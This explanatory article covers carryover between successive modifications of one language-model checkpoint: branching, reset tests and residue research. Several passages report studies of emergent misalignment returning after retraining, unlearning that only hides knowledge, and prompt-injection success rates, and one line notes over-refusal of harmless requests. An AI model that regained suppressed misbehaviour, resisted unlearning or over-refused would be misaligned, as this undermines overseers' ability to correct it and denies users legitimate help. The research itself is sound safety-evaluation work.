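# Carryover between successive fine-tunes, steering vectors and unlearning passes on one model checkpoint

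## The problem and the terms: carryover when one model is modified repeatedly

In the evaluation of language models, carryover is the effect that an earlier modification of a model has on a later measurement. The term comes from medicine, where it describes a treatment that still affects a patient after the next treatment has begun. The same problem arises with language models because developers and researchers often modify one model several times. They train it on new data, push its internal activity in a chosen direction, or train it to lose specific knowledge, and they test it after each change. If an earlier change still affects the model, the later score reflects both changes, and an evaluator who attributes the score entirely to the latest change is mistaken.

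Models are routinely modified more than once. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) points out that the demands on a model keep changing after training ends, as new regulations arrive, facts go out of date, and copyright holders find their work in the training data. Each of these may require another update to a model already in use. The paper calls such an update an intervention, and its definition includes a score for judging whether the update worked. Most interventions have their own score, and problems arise when someone computes it on a model that has already undergone a different intervention.

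### Checkpoints, fine-tunes, steering vectors and unlearning passes

A language model has an architecture, the plan of its layers and operations, and weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights that can be loaded into the architecture, as Hugging Face's *How do Transformers work?* explains. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, at a fraction of the cost. Because it changes the weights, every fine-tune produces a new checkpoint.

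When evaluators test a fine-tuned model for safety, they often measure its refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that it declines. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, counted a response as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of ten stock phrases like "I'm sorry". They checked the count against a trained classifier, which agreed on 97 to 99% of responses. Other safety measures can conflict with the refusal rate. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares a judge of harmfulness with a judge of compliance on the same fine-tuned models. For the one-billion-parameter Llama model, harmfulness fell over five passes through the training data while compliance with harmful requests rose overall. An evaluator who changed measures between two modifications could easily mistake such a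 difference for carryover.

A steering vector acts on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. In the simplest method that *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes, a researcher runs two contrasting prompts through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one set from the other. The difference is the steering vector, and adding it to the activations during generation shifts the model's behaviour. A popular refinement uses many pairs of prompts instead of one. This kind of steering does not permanently change the weights, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes, so switching it off should restore the original model. Embedded steering writes the vector into the weights, so it cannot be switched off. In both cases the evaluator measures the targeted behaviour with the steering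 in place. The score averages over uneven responses, because a vector that works on some inputs can have a weaker or even opposite effect on others.

Unlearning is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The data to remove form the forget set, and the data to keep form the retain set. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal result as a model that matches one retrained on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model takes too much compute to serve as a routine check, so evaluators use accuracy as a proxy. It should drop on the forget set and hold on the retain set and general tasks. One family of methods reverses the usual training objective on the forget set to raise the model's error there, often with an added term that protects the retain set. An unlearning pass is a single run of such a procedure.

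### The crossover trial

Medical researchers have thought hard about carryover because one of their standard designs, the crossover trial, depends on keeping it small. In a crossover trial, each patient receives two or more treatments in random order. In the simplest version, some patients take treatment A and then B, and the rest take B and then A. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Dwan, Li and colleagues, 2019), a reporting standard for such trials, defines each order as a sequence and the time a patient spends on one treatment as a period.

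Crossover trials are attractive because each patient serves as their own control, so lasting differences between people don't affect the comparison. In theory, a crossover trial needs half as many participants as an ordinary two-group trial to reach the same precision, according to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*. It usually needs even fewer, because two measurements on one person tend to vary less than measurements on two people.

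But the first treatment may still have an effect in the second period. If patients take a real drug and then a placebo, a lingering drug effect can make the placebo look effective. Investigators therefore separate the periods with a washout, an interval in which the earlier treatment wears off. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* bases the length of this interval on facts such as the drug's half-life. Dwan and colleagues observe that side effects or other reactions to an earlier treatment can also affect a patient's later responses. They distinguish carryover from a period effect, in which the outcome changes over time regardless of treatment, as in a seasonal illness. Period effects can also arise with a saved checkpoint, because the software that runs it or the judge model that scores it may well change between evaluations.

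Crossover trials suit chronic, stable conditions and treatments whose effects are short-lived and reversible. They fail if treatment A cures the patient in the first period, because B's effect then cannot be observed, as Penn State's *Lesson 15* points out. The effects of fine-tuning and unlearning are not obviously short-lived or reversible, and the closest medical parallel is probably education rather than medication. *Designing a stepped wedge trial* explains why researchers usually avoid crossover designs when the intervention is training health facility staff. The staff keep their new skills and continue to use them after the facility returns to the control condition.

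### An invented example

Suppose a model refuses 60% of a set of harmful requests. Intervention A truly adds 10 percentage points to that rate, and intervention B adds none. The evaluators have one working copy of the model and try to undo each intervention before applying the next, but A leaves a residue of 6 points in the next period, and B leaves a residue of 1 point.

| Order of testing (invented figures) | Refusal after A | Refusal after B | Apparent advantage of A |
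|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 70 | 66 (60 + 0 + 6) | 4 |
| B, then A | 71 (60 + 10 + 1) | 60 | 11 |
| Truth, with no residue | 70 | 60 | 10 |

A team that tests A first will conclude that the two interventions are nearly equal, and will credit B, which does nothing, with a gain of 6 points. A team that tests B first will slightly overrate A. Neither team can tell from its own scores that something went wrong. Averaging the two orders gives 7.5, which is still wrong because carryover is larger in one order than in the other. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, call this difference the carryover gap.

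Residue is whatever A left in the model or in the software that runs it, such as altered weights or a steering vector that someone forgot to switch off. Carryover is the effect of that residue on a particular measurement, here the 6 points on the refusal test. A large residue can produce no carryover on a given test. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes experiments in which small neural networks went through different early training and then identical later training. Their behaviour on the task converged, but their internal representations still contained information about how each had been trained. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, so the result shows that such a hidden trace is possible but not how common it is. That possibility means a score back at its old value does not prove that the model is back in its old state.

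### How a residue biases a later result

The invented example contains the simplest kind of bias, a shift in the starting level. B begins from 66 instead of 60, and the extra points look like an effect of B. Something similar appears in *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), which studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A setting called beta controls how far training may move the model from where it began. One group of models trained for 200 steps at a beta of 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 steps at 0.01. Both finished on the same setting, but over five random seeds the second group scored lower on logic, at −0.12 against +0.29. The second group also trained for twice as many steps, which may explain some of the difference. Comparing it with a group trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would have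 been fairer.

A residue can also change how the model responds to the next intervention without changing its starting level. Lu and colleagues took six copies of one partly pretrained model with about a billion parameters and trained each on a different kind of text for 500 million tokens (word fragments). All six then received the same instruction fine-tuning, after which they scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general capability. Next, all six received the same DPO training, which aimed at helpfulness and was unrelated to safety. Refusal fell by 32.2 points in the copy whose 500 million tokens were ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the copy whose tokens were safety material.

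Subtracting each copy's own starting score corrects for a shifted level, but it doesn't remove this kind of difference, because the starting scores already matched. How much the difference matters for a large commercial model is less clear. The gap between the two copies shrank to about half a point when the same 500 million tokens came after about four trillion tokens of earlier training. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) makes the same distinction for clinical treatments, using "carryover influence" when an earlier treatment merely lingers and "carryover effect" when it changes what the next treatment does.

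The last possibility is that a suppressed behaviour that seemed to be gone returns. Xu and colleagues applied an unlearning method to Yi-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, and cut its accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66 and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One round of fine-tuning on the forget set brought accuracy back to roughly 77%. This is called relearning, and its speed suggests that the method had mostly hidden the knowledge. In a sequence of evaluations, the next scheduled fine-tune might restore such knowledge, and the evaluator would then record it as newly taught. Fine-tuning on the forget set is the strongest trigger, however, and recovery was slower when Xu and colleagues used unrelated data instead.

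Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found a similar effect for bad behaviour rather than knowledge. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. Retraining on benign data quickly removed the misbehaviour, but a few steps of renewed malicious training brought it back in full. To separate the effect of the model's history from that of its current score, they began the renewed training from checkpoints with scores as close as possible to the original baseline. The longer the first round of training had lasted, the faster the misbehaviour returned. The first round had therefore left a residue that behavioural tests didn't detect at baseline but that still affected later training, at least when the model met the same kind of data again.

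### What each intervention does alone, and what a sequence does as a whole

Whether carryover counts as an error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A developer choosing between A and B needs to know what each does alone, so the score of 66 after B, which includes carryover from A, is the wrong figure. If the developer instead plans to release the model that went through A, the imperfect clean-up and then B, 66 is correct, since that model will refuse 66% of the requests. The carryover is then part of the sequence's effect, and an estimate that removed it would not describe the released model.

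Medicine uses different trial designs to test individual treatments and sequences of treatments. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* points out that doctors may know well how each drug in a treatment pathway performs by itself and still not know how the pathway performs. To test a pathway, investigators can randomise patients to an initial treatment and then randomise them again according to how they responded. The purpose of this design is to study how later stages depend on earlier ones.

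Kolbeinsson and colleagues study carryover between interventions applied in sequence to a language model. Their motivating case is a user who corrects a factual error in a model and later compresses the model to run on a phone. Testing compression on an unmodified model can't show whether the correction survives. They apply pairs of interventions in both orders and compute order sensitivity, which for fixed settings is the absolute difference between the two orders' scores on the same test. In the invented example, the final refusal rates are 66 and 71, so the order sensitivity is 5 points. Carryover also matters in unlearning when removal requests arrive one after another and each pass starts from the model that the last one produced. Xu and colleagues note that methods which balance forgetting and usefulness reasonably well on a single request often falter on a series, so a good result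 for one pass is weak evidence about later passes.

Because a checkpoint is a file, evaluators can measure what modifications A and B each do alone by applying each one to a fresh copy. Clinical investigators lack this option because a patient can take both treatments only one after the other.

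## Starting each intervention from a saved copy

Branching means giving each intervention its own copy of the same saved checkpoint. Evaluators should branch when they want to know what each intervention does alone. In the invented example, branching would give the true figures, 70% for A and 60% for B, because neither copy has received the other intervention.

### Why copies make a crossover unnecessary

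Researchers who run crossover experiments accept the risk of carryover because participants are scarce and differ from one another. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, reviewed 67 such experiments, with a median of 21 participants. A washout is often not feasible in software engineering because participants would have to unlearn a technique or tool. Only about 3% of the experiments included carryover in their statistical analysis, although all the papers cited guidelines for doing so.

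Copies of a checkpoint solve both problems without a crossover. Evaluators can make as many as they have room for, and the copies all start with identical weights. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) relies on this in an experiment modelled on animal studies in which one animal of a pair could end an electric shock and its partner could not. In 1964 Russell Church pointed out that the two animals differ, so the timing of the shocks suits one better than the other, and testing more pairs does not remove the bias. Two copies of a model have no such differences at the start. Chance still separates them once training begins, for example through the answers each copy samples, but it does not systematically favour either copy.

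Testing A and then B on one working copy saves no work over branching, since either approach takes two training runs and two evaluations. A crossover that tests both orders takes four of each, plus whatever the washout requires. Branches can also run at the same time on different machines. The main extra requirement is storage, which usually costs little compared with training.

Branching doesn't remove the randomness of training, so one branch per intervention can mislead. Evaluators should repeat each branch with different random seeds. The results also apply only to the checkpoint that the branches share. Schulz first ran eight pairs of copies from one starting checkpoint, then trained eight more starting checkpoints to test whether the result was specific to the first. The second comparison counted each checkpoint as one observation, regardless of how many pairs came from it. By the same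 logic, twenty branches from one checkpoint are twenty measurements of one model and can't show how other models would respond.

### State that can survive a reset

Branching works only if every copy starts from the original. Reloading the checkpoint file restores the weights, but an earlier intervention can still persist in the program that runs the model, in the text the model receives, or in the training software. Schulz cleared the prompt and reset the optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes) so that only the weights would connect two phases of training. The table lists these two sources of carryover and several others.

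| What can survive | How to clear it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, still active or merged | Reload the original file with no adapter attached | List active adapters and hash the weights in memory |
| Steering hook | End the process and start a new one | List attached hooks and compare output probabilities |
| Cached attention states | Restart the server or empty the cache | Run the same prompts with caching off |
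| System prompt, conversation history, agent memory | Start a new session with empty storage | Log the full text that reaches the model |
| Optimizer state | Create a new optimizer for each branch | Confirm that its step counter starts at zero |
| Quantized copy | Make a new one from each branch, with the same settings | Record the hash of its source file |
| Rounding error after subtracting an adapter | Reload the original file instead | Compare hashes |

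Leftover text is the channel with the clearest measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of several models in simulated workplaces, with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to ask the user before acting. Adding the policy cut the rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. This text alone had as large an effect on the older model as A had in the invented example. The effect of a system prompt left over from the previous evaluation could therefore easily be mistaken for an effect of the next intervention. Agents that save notes between sessions create a similar risk, because a new conversation can still load the old notes.

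The other channels follow from how the software and arithmetic work, but how much each would change a particular score has to be tested.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that fine-tuning adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. Software can keep the adapter separate or merge it by adding its values to the original weights. A separate adapter may still be active when an evaluator believes another has replaced it. After a merge, the adapter can no longer be switched off, and deleting its file doesn't change the merged model.

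Subtracting the adapter's values after a merge may not restore the original weights in low precision. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, keeps only about eight significant binary digits. Near 0.001 it can store only multiples of about 0.0000076. Suppose that a weight is 0.00001 and the adapter adds 0.001. The sum, 0.00101, rounds to about 0.001007, and subtracting 0.001 leaves about 0.000007, almost 30% less than the original weight. The same steps would leave a weight of 0.02 unchanged, because the spacing between storable numbers is the same at 0.02 and 0.021. The errors therefore fall mainly on weights that are small compared with the adapter's values. Their effect on behaviour may well be slight, but reloading the original file, when it is available, avoids them.

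A steering hook is a function that adds the steering vector to a chosen layer's output each time that layer runs. The hook exists only in the running program's memory, so the checkpoint file can be intact while the program steers every answer. Copying the original weights into the same running model may leave the hook in place. Starting a new process removes it, unless the start-up script attaches it again.

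**Cached attention states.** Attention is the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. Serving software often stores attention's intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice, and it may share them between requests that open with the same long prompt. These results depend on the weights that produced them, so if someone changes the weights or the adapter without emptying the cache, the new model continues from values that the old one computed. The answers then come from an unintended mixture of the two models.

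Optimizer state matters only if the next intervention, B, involves training. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps a running average of recent gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the error. Its usual setting retains 90% of the old average at each step. If B's training script resumes from the optimizer state saved after the previous intervention, A, then 35% of A's contribution to that average remains after ten steps and about 1% after 44. Adam also keeps an average of squared gradients, which controls the size of each step. The usual setting for this average retains 99.9% per step, so 37% of A's contribution remains after 1,000 steps, when a short fine-tune may already have ended. The script may also continue A's learning-rate schedule, so B would train at the wrong rate even if the averages were harmless.

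**Quantized copies.** Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. It produces a separate file that does not update when its source changes, so a server can keep using a quantized copy of A's model after the evaluators have restored the full-precision original. A subtler error is to test one branch in 16-bit form and another in 4-bit form, because any difference between them could then come from the compression rather than the intervention.

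Reloading also restores properties of the weights that no behavioural test would reveal. Schulz notes that some ways of rescaling a network's weights leave its outputs unchanged but alter how fast it trains. Because the experiment compared copies with different histories, Schulz had to standardise the scale of the trained weights before the second phase. Copies loaded from one file already have the same scale, but a copy counter-trained back to its old scores may not, which is one reason to prefer reloading.

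### A reset test

Evaluators can check for most of these residues with a short test before each branch. The test relies on records from the original model, which they have to collect before the first intervention.

1. Compare file hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from every byte of a file, and changing even one weight changes it. The comparison should cover the weights, the configuration, the prompt template and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
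2. Run a fixed set of prompts through the reloaded model, with the same software and settings as the original run. Some should concern the behaviour that the earlier intervention targeted, since a residue is most likely to appear there.
3. Compare the output probabilities with the stored originals. Probabilities for a fixed piece of text are more sensitive than generated answers. The probability of a word can fall from 90% to 80% without changing which word the model is most likely to choose.
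4. Repeat the run on the original model to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

Evaluators need to repeat measurements because the same weights and prompt do not always give exactly the same probabilities. Computers round after each addition, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. Serving software can change that order depending on the hardware and how many requests it processes together. The resulting noise varies between set-ups, so evaluators should measure it on the set-up they use, ideally at the same load as the real evaluation.

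Evaluators can also use the repeats to set a threshold. Suppose they run the original model 19 times and compute each run's average difference from the stored log probabilities. If the reset is clean and conditions are unchanged, the reloaded model's result is a twentieth draw from the same distribution, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. Treating a largest result as a failure therefore gives a false alarm rate of 5%, however the noise is distributed.

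The two checks detect different faults. A matching hash rules out a damaged or merged file, but not a hook or a stale cache. Matching probabilities make a hook or stale cache unlikely, at least on the prompts in the set, but don't rule out changes that affect only later training. Neither check covers the optimizer, so the training log needs a separate entry for it.

### A worked example

Suppose a team wants to compare six fine-tunes of a model with eight billion weights. At two bytes per weight, each full copy takes 16 gigabytes, so the original and the six fine-tuned copies take 112 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. For a model with a trillion weights, seven copies would take 14 terabytes.

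Adapters take up far less space. A common kind, the low-rank adapter, represents the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-16 adapter stores 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers. If the team adapts four such matrices in each of 32 layers, each adapter has about 16.8 million numbers and takes up 34 megabytes. The original and all six adapters then fit in 16.2 gigabytes.

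Saving disk space is a poor reason to choose adapters because they can change what the model learns. In Schulz's calibration run, low-rank adapters on the attention weights did not learn the training tasks reliably, so Schulz trained only 37.7 million of the model's own weights instead. A team that does the same can store just the changed weights, about 75 megabytes per branch, and combine them with the original file when needed.

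Suppose the team runs the reset test with 200 prompts (these figures are invented). Over 19 runs of the original model, the average difference in log probability lies between 0.001 and 0.003. Before the third fine-tune, the reloaded model gives 0.002, so the team proceeds. Before the fourth, it gives 0.041. The file hash matches, so the team checks the running software and finds a steering hook from a side experiment. After a restart, the difference is 0.002 again.

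The average can still hide a leftover effect on a few prompts. If five of the 200 prompts shift by 0.04 each, the average rises by 0.001, which may be within the noise. The team should look separately at the prompts that concern the earlier intervention, using the same 19 runs to judge how much that group normally varies.

### When branching is not possible

Some companies fine-tune models for customers but keep the weights on their own servers. A customer can start every tuning job from the original base model if the provider still offers it. If the provider has withdrawn it and the customer has only a tuned version, the next job has to build on that version. The customer also can't hash the weights or inspect the hooks and caches, so they can run only the parts of the reset test that use prompts.

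Even the name of a hosted model may not identify which model produced an answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that when requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 triggered a safeguard in the coding tool Claude Code, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The tool noted the switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so evaluators who wanted results for Fable 5 alone had to search the logs. Through the API, the same safeguard produced a refusal unless the evaluator had enabled the fallback. An evaluator who used Claude Code for one test and the API for the next could record a change in refusals that no intervention caused.

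Anyone can copy an open-weight model and branch from the published checkpoint, but the developer may already have fine-tuned it, merged other models into it or applied unlearning without saying so. Every branch inherits that history. A residue that shifts all scores equally cancels out when evaluators compare A with B, but one that changes how the model responds to training, like those Lu and colleagues found, does not. Evaluators can still report what A and B do to this checkpoint, but they can't assume the same effects in a model with fewer earlier changes.

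The third case is a deployed model that receives one update after another, so the team is studying the sequence itself. Saved copies are still useful. If the team keeps a checkpoint after every update, it can apply update B to both the original model and the one that already received update A, then compare the results. It can also return to an earlier checkpoint when something goes wrong.

### What system cards say about snapshots

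A system card is a developer's published report on testing a new model. It is often the only public record of which version the developer tested, and recent cards are fairly open about this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, explains that the company saves snapshots at various points in training and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Unless the card specifies otherwise, its results come from the final snapshots. External testers may receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

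The version tested can determine the result. In July, Anthropic reported testing two versions of Claude Opus 5 for their ability to run harmful influence campaigns. The helpful-only version was well below the capability needed to run such a campaign autonomously, while the fully trained model refused, which alone would have revealed little about capability. This comparison is close to branching, but it isolates the effect of safety training only if both versions descend from the same checkpoint and differ only in that training. The September card's description of its model evaluations does not include the point at which the helpful-only version separated from the main training run.

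Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so the card notes which of the two each evaluation used. The next release keeps this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the newer system card, found no meaningful differences in the card's introductory section on training. Two such models would have the same weight hash but different measured behaviour, so a usable record must also include the safeguards.

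In its card for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, OpenAI says that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, and so may differ from the original figures. It also warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare scores across cards. OpenAI ran many of its safety evaluations without system-level safeguards, but an outside test of prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions to try to redirect an agent, used a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, but the passage does not specify whether the older model also had safeguards enabled. On September 22 OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because the earlier runs had been misconfigured.

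Google DeepMind says in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that cards may change as the company improves or revises a model. One product name can therefore cover several versions, and someone who repeats a published evaluation a few months later may be testing different weights. An evaluator who uses a card's score as the baseline for a new intervention should first remeasure it on the version they have.

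## What an earlier fine-tune leaves behind

When evaluators train a model back to its old scores instead of reloading the original file, it can still respond differently to the next training run than the original would. There is fairly strong evidence that these leftover effects exist, but weaker evidence about how often they would distort a comparison between two unrelated interventions, because the models studied were small and the later training or test often resembled the earlier training.

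### Training, reversing and training again

Huang and colleagues ran their three-stage experiment on safety and on film-review sentiment as well as on emergent misalignment. For safety, they fine-tuned a model on safe answers to harmful requests, then on unsafe answers to reverse the change, then on safe answers again. They varied the length of the first stage and measured how fast the model learned in the third. They used base versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 with two to eight billion parameters, after light instruction tuning, so that earlier safety training would not interfere. (The Qwen checkpoint already had safety training, so they left it out of the safety test.)

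To match the model's scores to the original baseline before the third stage, the researchers evaluated it every 128 steps during the reversal until it neared that baseline. They then tested every step in that window and picked the one closest to the baseline, allowing a difference of half a percentage point for safety and sentiment and three points for misalignment. In every task and model family they tested, relearning was faster after a longer first stage, as already described for emergent misalignment.

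The checkpoints were matched less closely than these tolerances imply. A safety rate from 1,000 sampled answers has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, three times the tolerance. The misalignment test has only 44 prompts, so one answer can move the score by more than two points. Some checkpoints that looked equal probably differed by a few points. But random errors of this size alone would not explain why relearning speed varied consistently with the length of the first stage across tasks.

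The same checkpoints also contained a more direct trace. After the reversal had returned Gemma's safety score to baseline, the team measured the probability it assigned to the safe answers from the first stage. The typical probability per token was about 26% higher than in the base model when the first stage had lasted 128 steps, and about 40% higher when it had lasted 1,024. For positive film reviews, the increases were about 11% and 14%. For the misalignment data, the probability rose less regularly.

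Part of the increase over the base model may come from the reversal itself, because the base model had received neither stage and training on negative film reviews probably makes film reviews of any kind more likely. A copy trained only on the reversal would have been a better comparison. The further increase with a longer first stage is stronger evidence of carryover.

### The rebound and driving forces

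Huang and colleagues explain both the quick reversal and the quick relearning with an equation for how one small step of fine-tuning changes the share of safe answers. They split the change into a driving force and a rebound force. The driving force comes from the new training data and is large when those data resemble the model's existing safe answers. The rebound force comes from the model's own current answers. Fine-tuning makes the training answers more probable and the current answers less probable, so a model that nearly always answers safely loses mostly safe answers, and a misaligned model loses mostly unsafe ones. The rebound force acts only during training.

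How training on one answer affects the others depends on a matrix called the kernel. In the simplest case, the identity kernel, training on an answer directly adjusts only that answer's own score. If the model gives a single-token answer, the change in the safe share S is

ΔS = η · S(1 − S) · [ (a·p − n·p) + (−S·Σaᵢ² + (1 − S)·Σnᵢ²) ]

Here η is the learning rate, p is the distribution of answers in the training data, a is the model's distribution over answers when it answers safely, and n is its distribution when it does not. The product a·p is the sum, over all answers, of each answer's probability under a times its probability under p. The first pair of terms in the square brackets is the driving force, and the second pair is the rebound force.

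The sum Σaᵢ² measures how concentrated the safe answers are. It equals 1 if the model always refuses with the same sentence and 0.1 if it uses ten sentences equally often. If each sentence counts as one token, a model that refuses 90% of the time and spreads its unsafe answers over ten options has a rebound force of −0.89 with one refusal sentence and −0.08 with ten. Refusals that always use the same sentence are therefore much easier to undo.

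How fast a model relearns a behavior depends on how strongly the new training pushes it toward that behavior. In the invented case below, two models each refuse 60% of requests, and both are now trained on the same refusal sentence. One of them had been trained on that sentence before and then had that training reversed.

| Invented figures | No earlier training | Trained, then reversed |
|---|---|---|
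| Refusal rate | 60% | 60% |
| Share of refusals that use the sentence | 10% | 50% |
| Driving force | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Rebound force | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Sum | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The second model's refusal rate initially rises more than four times as fast, although both models would get the same score on a refusal test. The test measures only whether a model refuses, so it misses the earlier fine-tune's remaining effect on how the model refuses.

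The team tested the prediction about narrowness with four sets of refusals to the same harmful requests, ranging from one fixed sentence to answers in ten different styles. At equal safety levels, models trained on the narrower sets lost safety faster, including when the later data were general instructions unrelated to safety. An evaluator measuring how much an ordinary fine-tune weakens refusal could therefore get a larger figure just because earlier safety training used a template.

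The two forces are too complex to compute at the scale of a language model, so the experiments test only the direction of the predictions. The theory also assumes that the kernel stays fairly stable during training, and it covers supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers.

### The last data before instruction tuning

Training that a developer counts as pretraining can also leave an imprint, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment on copies that differed in 500 million tokens of late pretraining. After instruction tuning, the copy trained on ordinary web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the copy trained on safety text refused 88.2%, so the safety text had not raised the refusal rate at that stage. The table shows how many percentage points of refusal each copy then lost in preference training on each set of harmful requests, and adds three control conditions.

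| Late pretraining data | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 21.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 | 37.8 |
| Web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |
| Filtered web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 | 20.9 |
| Safety text, then filtered web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 35.9 |

The last two rows compare training orders. Both copies were trained on the same billion tokens, but refusal fell 15 points less in the copy trained on the safety text last. When 500 million tokens of filtered web text followed the safety text, the protection disappeared. A later stage of training can therefore remove the residue of an earlier stage as well as leave its own.

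The effect also depended on the content of the training text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. Another copy was trained on essays and guidelines about how AI models should behave. This text contained more explicit refusals but gave no consistent protection, so it is unlikely that the safety copy had just memorised refusal phrases. Mathematical text did not help either. Synthetic educational text gave partial protection, and after preference training that copy's refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety copy's. The reason is unclear.

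A similar gap appeared when the team replaced preference training with reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good answers) on finding greatest common divisors. The web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety-text copy's by 6.1. The gap also appeared in Pythia, another model family, although its two copies began at different refusal rates.

The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier of harmful output showed at most a weak difference between the copies. The safety-text copy had mainly kept a general tendency to refuse.

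The gap shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller share of the model's training. When they equalled about 1% of the earlier training data, the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal. (This figure is a little higher than the difference in the table because it includes test prompts that overlap with the safety text.) At 0.1% it preserved 3.0 points, but with a standard deviation of 4.5 over three seeds. At about 0.01%, the late checkpoint mentioned earlier, the effect nearly vanished. Shortening the window at the early checkpoint gave a similar result. The effect was clear with 50 million tokens and almost absent with five million.

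A fine-tune's share of training tokens can't fully explain how much it leaves behind. A typical fine-tune is tiny compared with pretraining, so by this measure it should leave almost nothing. Huang and colleagues used only 8,192 examples per stage, a minute fraction of what their models had read, and still found faster relearning. They trained on the same data again, and a small residue may have the most effect in that case.

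### Skills that look equally good but fade at different rates

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a model's current score on a skill predicts how well it retains that skill after further fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on web text, trained them on music texts until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. For some models, the pretraining data had already included part or all of the music texts.

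Before the chemistry training, early exposure made almost no difference to how well the models predicted music texts. Afterwards, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less. An evaluator studying how chemistry training affects musical knowledge would therefore measure a different amount of forgetting in each model, and could not have predicted those differences from the scores before training.

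The models with early exposure had also seen more music data in total, so the team ran a second comparison in which every model saw the music data exactly once. Moving some of that data into pretraining made the music score worse at first but better after the chemistry training. Early exposure also helped in a one-billion-parameter model, and when the team replaced music or chemistry with general instruction data. The team measured prediction error throughout because models this small score close to chance on most question-answering tests.

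The team analysed a simplified linear network to explain the result. Without early exposure to music, the network never forms music-specific features. It can learn music only by altering features it also uses for other text, and later chemistry training overwrites those features. With early exposure, it forms separate music features, which chemistry training does not change.

### Same rewards, different learning speed

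In the experiments above, the copies read different data or trained for different lengths of time. Schulz kept the data fixed and varied only whether a model's rewards depended on its answers, a design copied from paired shock experiments on animals. Two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, played a two-turn game, choosing A or B on each turn. One copy usually received a reward after answering B and then A, and rarely otherwise. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both received a small penalty for choosing B on the first turn, to imitate the effort of pressing a panel in the animal experiments.

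After 64 updates, both copies learned a new version of the game with different answer symbols. Only the weights carried over, because of the resets described earlier. To standardise their scale, Schulz divided each hidden unit's incoming weights by their overall size and multiplied its outgoing weights by the same amount.

In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers learned the new game faster than its partner. The average improvement of these copies was 4.02 percentage points larger than their partners' (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16). Improvement was measured as the gain in expected reward over each copy's starting level, averaged over several points during training.

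The starting scores did not always predict which copy would learn faster. The new game had four possible target sequences, and on two of them the faster learners began slightly behind. After four updates they led by about 10 and 12 percentage points in the probability of giving the target sequence. After 16 updates both copies had reached about the same level, so a comparison made only then would have found almost no difference.

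The result held in eight more starting checkpoints, where the average effect was 3.02 points, and in four checkpoints of a model about three times as large, where it was 3.90 points. Copies that had received no reward training learned about as slowly as the partners trained on random rewards. Most of the difference therefore came from the benefit of meaningful rewards, and random rewards did little harm.

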